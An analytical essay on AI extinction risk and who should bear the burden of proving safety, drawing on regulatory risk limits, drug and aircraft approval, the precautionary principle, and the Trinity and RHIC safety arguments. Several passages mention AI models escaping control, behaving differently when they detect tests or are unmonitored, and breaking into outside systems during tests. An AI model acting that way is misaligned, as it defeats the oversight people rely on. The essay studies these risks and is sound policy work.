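This is an average over many imaginary repetitions, not a prediction. The catastrophe does not happen in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and everyone dies in the remaining case.

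The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, suggests that people should reject a gamble if they would reject a project certain to cause the same expected number of deaths. He thought it obvious that no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. Hardly anyone would approve a chatbot certain to kill 800,000. An AI system that saved several million lives would be a harder case, and a developer could also count any lives that would be lost through delay. Expected-value reasoning has no fixed limit on risk, so large enough benefits can justify almost any risk.

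The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to judging risks by expected value. First, by this standard, a one in 100,000 chance that 50 people die is better than a one in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because it halves the expected deaths. Someone who especially dreads disasters might reasonably choose the risk to one person instead. Second, the standard favours exposing one person to a 90% chance of death over exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each, although exposing the 100 people spreads the danger more fairly.

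Only the first objection matters much for extinction, since everyone would face the same danger. That objection suggests that 800,000 understates the loss. If 800,000 people died in an ordinary disaster, the survivors could care for the injured, rebuild and learn from the mistake. Extinction would leave no survivors and would also prevent every future life. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. By that estimate, even a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

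Häggström does not base his argument on such calculations, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can make any other consideration look trivial. In Pascal's wager, for example, the slightest chance of heaven outweighs everything on earth. He also sees no need to discuss people in the distant future when those alive now are in danger. His caution about tiny probabilities makes sense for a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup>, but it gives little reason to ignore a chance of one in 10,000, a risk that safety regulators deal with routinely.

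### What regulators tolerate

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, sets an upper limit on the tolerable yearly risk of death and a much lower level at which a risk is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, a company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation restates these limits in a 2026 consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, and adds figures for large radiation accidents.

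| What could happen | Upper limit, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| A given worker dies | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| A given member of the public dies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident at a major industrial site kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | None given |
| Radiation from accidents at a nuclear site kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

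HSE calls its figures guidelines and notes that the limits for individuals "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain.

Meeting the upper limit is therefore only the first requirement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical plants and since withdrawn, has the operator explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done it. To help inspectors judge when a cost is grossly disproportionate, the guidance values a life at about £1.65 million and mentions a suggestion that operators near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the lives saved. A precaution that halved a one in 10,000 chance of extinction would save an expected 400,000 lives, worth £660 billion at that value, so a developer following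 this guidance could hardly reject it as too expensive.

### Why limits for individuals do not carry over

HSE's limit of one in 5,000 a year applies to the chance of an accident that kills 50 people, while its limit of one in 10,000 a year applies to one member of the public's chance of being killed. The two limits measure different things, so the higher probability doesn't make the first one looser. Suppose a chemical plant stands beside a town of 50,000, and once in 5,000 years an accident there kills 50 residents at random. Each resident then has a yearly risk of only one in five million. The limit for individuals would allow such accidents far more often, so HSE needs a separate limit to protect the town. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues write in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers also get these limits wrong.

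For an event that would kill everyone, the two measures are equal, because each person's chance of dying from it is the same as the chance that it happens. A regulator that applied only the individual limit of one in 10,000 a year would therefore tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of human extinction every year. HSE did not intend this. It set the limit for risks that some people bear in the wider interest of society, and extinction would leave no society to benefit.

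The chemical plant guidance extends the 50-death limit by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. For 1,000 deaths this gives a limit of one in 100,000 a year, and the guidance puts the broadly acceptable level 100 times lower, at one in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues chose the same figure of one in 10 million for their imaginary AI model. For eight billion deaths, the same rule gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year. Kent made a similar calculation from British rules on radioactive waste and got one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, or one in 10<sup>22</sup> if future lives count.

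Nobody could show that an AI system meets such limits, and there are good reasons not to take them literally. HSE based its 50-death limit on the risk ministers had tolerated from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, and warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations. Kent accepts that his own limits may be too strict once an activity's benefits are considered. His limits are also far below the natural chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, which he puts at between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. Some physicists have argued that a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural risk. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

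But the risk in the most alarming forecasts from inside the industry is too high even by the lenient test. Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% within a decade, which averages more than 1% a year, over 100 times HSE's limit for a single member of the public. His estimate covers the whole industry and could be badly wrong, but a developer that shares it can conclude that the risk is too high without deciding how to adjust the limits for very large disasters. That adjustment matters mainly to developers who believe the risk is much smaller.

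Few developers have published a number comparable with these limits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, not explicit levels of tolerable risk. In aviation, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can support a claim to meet this limit with long records of how parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable records for a model that might seize control. They could still state the level of risk they consider tolerable, and outsiders could then dispute it.

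### Have people agreed to the risk?

Someone who signs up for a chatbot agrees to the terms of a service, not to the company using her subscription to build something that could kill her neighbours. The use of AI products by hundreds of millions of people is therefore not consent to that risk. Many people also use AI because their employers require it. A user would be no safer if she stopped, so her continued use is little evidence that she accepts the danger. A subscriber who knows the risks and helps to pay for them has a weaker complaint than someone who has never used AI, but she cannot consent for anybody else. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, similarly distinguishes risks to a whole society, which people seldom choose, from individual risks such as those of a fatty diet.

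Häggström would settle for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He thinks no such consent exists at present. An election would give the decision some legitimacy, because opponents could argue their case and vote out a government that got it wrong, but the losing voters would not have consented. American voters also cannot consent on behalf of people in Brazil or India, and a later election could not reverse an extinction. A referendum could ask a narrower question, such as whether companies may build systems that carry more than a stated risk. Voters would need an estimate of the risk from someone they trusted.

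Surveys are a poor substitute for consent, though they show that the public is far from enthusiastic agreement. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* cites a 2026 Pew Research Center study in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. It also cites a survey by the jobs website Glassdoor in which the share of American employees who viewed AI favourably fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. The article concludes that voters would probably end the development of more powerful AI. The figures do not support so strong a claim, since people can be concerned about a technology without wanting to ban it, and employees may dislike AI because it threatens their jobs or makes their work worse.

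A British poll from January 2025 addressed the question of a safety case more directly. YouGov conducted it for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, and Time magazine reported the results. Of those polled, 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% would ban AI that is smarter than humans. Respondents give nothing up by supporting safety in a survey, and their answers might change if the question mentioned slower medical progress. Even so, a developer that claims the public's tacit consent has to explain why such a large majority would support requiring proof of safety.

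*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that non-experts may reasonably regard the chance that the experts are wrong as a large part of the danger. This seems sensible when the experts' own estimates range from negligible to more than 10%, though developers sometimes attribute such caution to ignorance.

### The charge against utilitarians

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, accused utilitarians at AI companies of being willing to take risks that the public would refuse. The essay concerns total utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever or whatever experiences it. If AI systems could be conscious and far happier than humans, a total utilitarian might prefer a universe full of them to one with people in it. The essay warns that some might risk human extinction to keep open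 the chance of such a future, even if they could guarantee human survival instead.

The evidence that AI staff think this way is thin. The essay cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. His figure does not come from a survey. The essay also lists friendships, marriages and career links between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. These links reveal little about what anyone would do with a dangerous model, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

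A utilitarian could reply that the theory usually gives strong reasons for caution. A one in 10,000 risk of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and counting future generations makes extinction far worse. This reply is incomplete, because happy AI systems might make up for the lost human lives. But a utilitarian who relied on that would need to be confident that the AI systems would be conscious and live good lives. A system that had escaped its developers' control would give very little assurance of either.

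People can also take too much risk without holding an unusual moral theory. Häggström attributes the behaviour of AI companies to more familiar causes, such as commercial pressure, confidence that they can solve the problems in time, and the belief that somebody else will build the system if they do not. The essay suggests that the American government may eventually need to block the influence of utilitarians within AI companies. If the government set the tolerable risk itself and required developers to show that they had met it, the same limit would apply to utilitarians and to executives who only wanted to beat a competitor. Officials would not have to investigate anyone's beliefs.

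## Should builders prove safety, or critics prove danger?

Suppose a developer and its critics cannot settle whether a planned AI system might escape human control. The developer may build the system if the burden of proof is on the critics, but not if the burden is on the developer.

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the Berkeley computer scientist argued that developers should have to show that their systems meet stated safety criteria before anyone uses or sells them, and "if that's not possible, so be it". He repeated the principle that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), adding that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way.

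### Why the builder might owe the proof

A developer knows how it trained its model and what its internal tests found, and it can run more tests whenever it likes, whereas outsiders know what it chooses to publish. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that a job applicant who had to disprove an employer's AI-generated integrity score might lack the means to do so.

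Outsiders sometimes find flaws that builders miss. Russell's research group showed that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual style. But researchers could examine at least one of those programs closely because its makers had published it. Critics can't test a model that its developer hasn't built yet.

The developer also chose the risk and expects to profit from it. If critics had to prove danger, outsiders would pay for the safety research while the company kept the earnings. This fairness argument rests mostly on the developer's choice, since a charity that created the same risk would owe the same proof. Profit matters more as a reason for distrust. A company that expects to earn billions from a model will be tempted to read ambiguous results favourably, so whoever requires it to prove safety also has to check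 its evidence.

The remaining reason for putting the burden on builders is that some mistakes are permanent. A developer that is wrongly refused permission can come back with better evidence, but if it is wrongly given permission and the system kills everyone, nobody can correct the mistake. This seems to be the best reason where extinction is possible, but it has little force for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

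### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) turns the principle into a procedure. A regulator lists the kinds of catastrophe that concern it and sets a maximum tolerable risk for each. The developer must then show that its work stays below every limit. The paper's illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for a major AI-enabled biological attack, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. The paper does not specify whether these limits apply per year, per model or per company, so a regulator would have to decide.

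The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it. One proposed test starts with 100 models that behave identically. An unspecified number of them have learned to disobey when their inputs suggest that no one is monitoring them, and the developer must identify these by examining the models' internals. According to Wasil and colleagues, research on model internals had not, as of 2024, produced a finding that could meaningfully support a claim of safety. They also propose inspecting the company's security against theft, safety culture and emergency plans.

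Russell would start with less ambitious minimum requirements, such as proof that a system will not copy itself or break into other computers. He proposed these because, as he admitted in July 2023, nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity. He accepted that a system could meet the requirements and still be dangerous. Computers now run any program they do not recognize as malicious, and for the longer term he suggested changing the hardware so that it runs a program only after checking a proof that the program is safe.

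*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. The project's technical teams would have to make a safety case to its board at each of a series of checkpoints. If they could not, the project would stop there, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how to make one.

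The best-known public demand of this kind is a statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Russell and two of the most cited researchers in AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

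Unlike Russell's Senate proposals, the statement covers development as well as release, which makes it close to the strong duty. But it does not specify who would judge the evidence. A company can apply to a regulator and appeal against its decision, but no such procedure exists for a scientific consensus. The requirement of public support also goes beyond proof of safety, since voters might reject a system that every expert considered safe. That requirement is better understood as an answer to the problem of consent. It is also unclear whether a developer could ever satisfy the first condition without building the system.

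### How aircraft and drugs win approval

Some developers accept the comparison with licensed products. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough.

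The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It first decides which safety rules apply and adds special conditions for any feature the rules don't cover. The manufacturer then has to show, through calculations, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets every rule and condition. Every aircraft built to the design also needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers.

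A manufacturer can build prototypes without a type certificate and fly them under an experimental certificate. Aviation therefore supports requiring proof of safety before passengers board, but gives little support for requiring it before construction. It also shows the risk of relying on evidence from the builder. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing then admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

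The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervenes earlier, requiring a company to get permission before giving a new drug to people. The company normally has to supply results from animal tests first. It then tests the drug on a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, and afterwards on larger groups of patients. The FDA approves the drug for a stated use if the evidence shows that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks, so it can approve even a very toxic cancer drug.

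American law reached this position in two steps, each after a disaster. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as a raspberry-flavoured elixir. The company had checked the taste and smell but not the toxicity, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

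Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to submit evidence of safety before it sold a new drug. The company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. She still had not approved it when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required "substantial evidence" that a drug works and ended automatic approval, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

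The US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both required companies to supply evidence, but the 1962 law changed what happened if the regulator did nothing. A law on AI would have to settle the same point. If an AI agency were overworked, the 1938 rule would let models through by default, while the 1962 rule would hold them up.

The thalidomide case also exposed a gap in the controls on drugs not yet on sale. While Kelsey was refusing to approve the drug, the company had already supplied it as an experimental product to more than 1,000 American doctors, who had given it to some 20,000 patients.

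Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of system "approval regulation", which combines compulsory testing with a veto that depends on the results. The veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standards are usually higher than their own. Companies with other drugs in development also want the regulator to trust them next time. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group, credits the FDA with organizing an entire field of expertise about medicines, and thinks AI, whose developers have commercial reasons to stay secretive, needs something similar.

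### Where the comparison fails

Regulators approve a drug for a particular disease and an aircraft for carrying people, but a single frontier model might both write software and give medical advice. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026) complains that even the FDA's rules for medical devices suit products with fixed and limited outputs, not AI systems that their makers keep updating. This weakens the case for approving a model once, as a whole. It is a weaker objection to a narrower duty to show that a model will not cause any of a few named catastrophes. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns that if people treat AI as a single thing, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. Limiting the duty to a short list of catastrophes is one protection against that.

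Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that researchers have studied liver damage so thoroughly that they can measure the risk and assign it probabilities. AI regulators have no comparable list of the ways a model might seize control, so they can't rely on a fixed set of tests, which makes approval less trustworthy. But their ignorance is also a reason to expect more from the builder, who understands the system better than they do.

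A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* observes that regulators can approve a drug even if nobody fully understands how it works. They can do so because patients are similar enough for a trial to predict how later patients will respond. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably reveal it. AI developers are better placed than drug companies to find everyday errors, since they can run a model millions of times at little cost. But they cannot repeatedly test whether it would take over the world if it had the chance, and a model that detects the test may behave differently. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, but still treats them as the goal.

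AI could do more harm than a drug, and this difference does the most to strengthen the builder's duty to prove safety. A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, and the regulator can withdraw it. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children, but the harm ended soon after doctors stopped prescribing it. Nobody could recall a model that had copied itself onto computers around the world, and its victims would include people who had never used AI.

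AI systems have varied uses and their trials can't be repeated, which makes their safety harder to prove. But the harm they could do is unlimited, which gives the public more reason to demand proof. People who say builders shouldn't have to prove safety because AI is unlike a drug usually mention only the first two differences.

### Why critics might owe the proof

John Stuart Mill wrote in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the burden of proof is supposed to lie with those who are against liberty. On this view, a scientist does not need to show that her research is harmless before she starts it. Most research is harmless, no one can foresee what it will discover, and a government that could demand proof of safety could use that power against work it disliked. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner adds that no regulator 30 years ago predicted what people would do with the internet,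 and that stricter rules would have been disastrous.

But Mill also thought that society may interfere to prevent harm to others, and modern freedom of research already has exceptions for that reason. A scientist who wants to test a drug on people needs approval and the participants' consent. The presumption of liberty therefore protects most AI research, including nearly all academic work, but is much weaker for a training run that its own sponsor believes could kill people.

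Critics of the duty reply that the belief is speculative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organizations change slowly. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful system pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether it is above zero. A year earlier, they argued that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer to build resilience through defences that would help whichever forecast proves right, and warn that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would make society more fragile.

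A team of forecasters who expect superhuman AI much sooner replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that a government can't sensibly set a risk aside because it is speculative, since it would then prepare only for familiar kinds of disaster. Later that year, some of them wrote an article with Narayanan and Kapoor. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that nobody had solved alignment. They still disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive, and much of their dispute over the burden of proof seems to follow from that.

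The charge of speculation is now a little weaker. Anthropic admits that models have since broken into real outside systems during tests. This shows that a model can get out of the setting its developer intended, but the claim that one would go on to seize power is as speculative as before.

Slow approval can also kill people. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved about three years after it became available in Europe, and several years later still for high blood pressure and angina. The article cites estimates that this and similar delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Such estimates depend on guesses about how many doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but the basic complaint is sound. People who die for lack of a drug are harder to identify than people poisoned by a bad one, so a regulator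 gets little blame for waiting.

Established companies may benefit from the burden too. If a safety case costs $50 million, a firm with billions in revenue can pay for it, but a start-up with $20 million cannot. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which favours approval before sale, concedes that the FDA's requirements hinder competition between drug companies. This is a strong objection to applying the duty to small models, but a weaker one at the frontier, where training already costs so much that few companies can attempt it.

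### Ball's case against a licensing body

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, agrees that the risks are serious but opposes a licensing agency. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one body could understand every risk from such a general technology. He expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the agency, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power.

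By June 2026, Ball thought the United States had acquired a licensing regime by accident. The administration had set up a testing programme for frontier models that it called voluntary. Then officials learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw it. In *What Should Be Done*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball complained that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and judged it worse than an open one because companies had almost no way to dispute a decision.

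That episode is good evidence against giving a developer the burden of proof without telling it the standard of proof, but weaker evidence against licensing itself. In *Leviathan Waking*, also in Hyperdimensional, Ball himself contrasts the treatment of Fable with that of a new drug. The FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons Congress has listed, must explain the refusal in writing, and faces appeals that can end in court. Ball does not want an "FDA for AI", but he wants a law that constrains the government as well as the industry.

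His other objection is that developers learn what safety requires by watching many people use their models, and a company that must prove safety first loses this evidence. Cybersecurity did develop this way, through decades of attacks and repairs. But the method only works for failures that people survive and can study, so it doesn't help with the first catastrophe they would not survive.

Ball would have the government certify private auditors, who would inspect companies instead of approving each model. He argues that licensing individual models would work poorly because developers make many of them and may soon be changing them every day. At first, the auditors would mostly check whether a company was following its own safety framework. Ball accepts criticism of this as legitimate, but answers that the companies are currently best placed to write good frameworks. He also disclosed that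 he was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies the auditors would inspect.

Ball and Amodei disagree less than the argument over licensing suggests. Ball considers making certification compulsory for the largest developers, who would then have to satisfy someone else before carrying on. Amodei would allow private bodies to do the testing and wants protection against political favouritism. They differ mainly over whether the government should have the power to block a particular model.

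### Which mistake costs more?

Each side can point to deaths that the other side's rule could cause. Suppose that if an AI system is safe, it will lead to medicines that save 2.5 million people a year, but requiring a safety case would delay it by two years. If the system is dangerous, it will kill all eight billion people unless the safety case reveals the danger and stops the system from being built.

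| | The system is dangerous | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer builds it now | 8 billion deaths | No loss |
| The developer has to make a safety case | No loss | 5 million deaths from the delay |

The better rule depends on *p*, the probability that the system is dangerous. Building now costs *p* × 8 billion expected deaths, and waiting costs (1 − *p*) × 5 million. The two are equal when

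*p* = 5 million / (8 billion + 5 million) ≈ 1/1,600

If *p* is 1%, building now leads to 80 million expected deaths and waiting leads to just under five million, so the developer should have to wait. If *p* is one in 10,000, building now leads to 800,000 expected deaths and waiting still leads to about five million, so the developer should go ahead.

The answer depends heavily on how many people the worst outcome would kill. If a dangerous system would kill one million people, the break-even probability rises to 83%, and critics should have to show that disaster is likely before anyone stops the work. If the safety case took 20 years, waiting could lead to 50 million deaths, and the break-even probability would be about one in 160. If waiting would prevent only half of the catastrophes, perhaps because a competitor would build the same system, the break-even probability would be about one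 in 800.

Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are far above all the extinction thresholds here, but they cover the whole industry over many years, and one system's share of the risk could be much smaller. Someone who trusts no estimate, like Narayanan and Kapoor, cannot use the table. The dispute is then about how to act without probabilities, the problem the precautionary principle is supposed to solve.

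### Precaution that does not forbid everything

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which recommends only cost-effective measures. In 1998, scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further and declared that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

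The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precautions themselves. A country that bans nuclear power because reactors might melt down may burn more coal, which also kills people. If a possible harm is enough to forbid an action, the country can neither run its reactors nor close them. Sunstein thinks people find the principle's advice clear because they notice one risk and overlook the other. A strong rule for AI would similarly forbid both building a system that might kill everyone and delaying it when patients might die as a result.

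Sunstein rejected some forms of precaution but accepted a special precautionary rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Philosophers have tried to say exactly when such a rule should apply.

Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too timid for daily life, since it would keep everyone out of cars. Gardiner, who borrows his main conditions from John Rawls, restricts it to cases in which:

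- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that caution guarantees;
- the alternatives to caution could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept;
- the outcomes in question are realistic.

AI probably meets the first condition, given how widely the estimates vary. Extinction clearly meets the third. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that the fourth is met, but developers would find that difficult to dispute given their own warnings.

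The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy person with a decent income might give up a few years of faster progress without much regret. But a patient with a fatal disease could lose everything by waiting, and a billion very poor people would hardly agree that they have little to gain. Gardiner's rule fits much better if caution means postponing the benefits than if it means giving them up for good.

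Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He adds a consistency requirement, under which a precaution must pass the same test that justified it. Suppose an action fails the test if there is a plausible mechanism by which it could lead to human extinction. A plan to build superintelligence then calls for a precaution, if one accepts the mechanisms that AI researchers describe. A two-year delay passes the test unless someone can describe a plausible way for the delay to lead to extinction. Patients would die during the delay, but that is a different and smaller harm than extinction.

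A permanent ban is harder to defend, because superintelligence might one day be the only protection against some other threat to humanity. A delay could also fail if it let a developer who took no precautions get ahead.

Steel would choose the least burdensome of the precautions that pass. Winter and Bullock (*Radical Optionality*, 2026) believe that some measures could reduce the risk from AI without meaningfully slowing AI development. If those measures were sufficient, Steel's rule would favour them over a compulsory safety case. If they were not, it would still favour a compulsory safety case over a ban, as long as a developer had some realistic chance of making the case.

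## How were earlier experiments with a possible catastrophic outcome justified?

Several times since the 1940s, scientists have asked whether an experiment they wanted to run could cause a disaster. Some wrote something close to a safety case. In most of these episodes, the people who judged the safety argument also wanted the experiment to go ahead.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately, but Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the early bomb research, wanted an answer before the work continued. Teller and the physicist Emil Konopinski studied the problem. The Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in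 the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

The best-known written version of the argument is a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin finished in August 1946, a year after the test, so it may not match the reasoning the scientists relied on at the time.

A fusion reaction, like a fire, spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly as radiation from its electrons. The three physicists compared this loss with the energy that nitrogen could release at each temperature. Where they had no measurements, they assumed the worst, for example that colliding nuclei were about as likely to react as they plausibly could be. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses exceeded gains by a factor of only about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough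 air to that temperature.

This was a good argument by the standards of a modern safety case, with pessimistic assumptions and a stated margin. The physicists still acknowledged a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent nevertheless considers the argument a fairly definitive refutation.

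The best-known estimate of the risk is three in a million. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent doubts that any calculation gave this result, since the written report contains no probability. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did consider three in a million about the highest risk the war effort could justify. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a proposed measure of the risk of losing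 control of AI the "Compton constant".

If Compton's account is right, a bad enough result would have stopped the test. But he had chosen the limit himself, and secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking the argument. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who had not worked on the bomb, feared that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He worried more that the public might turn against science altogether if it later learned that scientists had taken such a risk on a flimsy argument.

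### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm them but seems to have started a bigger controversy by mentioning another possible disaster, involving objects called strangelets. He called that disaster "not plausible", but journalists were soon asking whether the machine was safe.

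Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They reported in September 1999 and revised their paper the next year as Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They dismissed the black hole quickly, because gravity would be far too weak in such collisions. The second fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent collision could trigger a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They answered it with the cosmic-ray argument:

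1. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. They have been colliding throughout the history of the universe, sometimes at energies as high as RHIC's.
2. About 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached the Earth by now.
3. None of them triggered the change, because the Earth still exists.
4. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. If 10<sup>47</sup> collisions did no harm, the chance that RHIC's will do any is at most about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> / 10<sup>47</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>.

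Strangelets were harder to rule out. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many particles called strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. The reviewers thought it unlikely that strangelets were stable, that they could have a negative charge, or that RHIC could make them.

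Cosmic rays have also struck the Moon's bare surface for billions of years without turning it into strange matter, but this was limited evidence that RHIC was safe. A strangelet from such an impact would be moving fast and might break up before it stopped, whereas RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space, which could also leave slow strangelets. These would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Because astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, the three physicists calculated that the chance of a disaster over RHIC's ten years was below two in 100 million.

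Jaffe and colleagues pointed out a gap in this reasoning. A strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay long before it reached a star, but might survive long enough to do harm on Earth. They did not think the gap mattered, because they considered the theoretical arguments sufficient without evidence from space. They saw "no reason to delay" the machine.

Kent's example of an experiment certain to kill 120 people was aimed at this limit, because a two in 100 million chance of killing the six billion people then alive amounts to 120 expected deaths. The original papers contained more basic mistakes. The Brookhaven reviewers first described that limit as 100 million times lower than safety required, but a limit 100 million times higher would allow the near-certain destruction of the Earth. They also found "a comfortable margin of error" in a limit of about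 one in 10,000. After Kent's criticism, they withdrew these remarks and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

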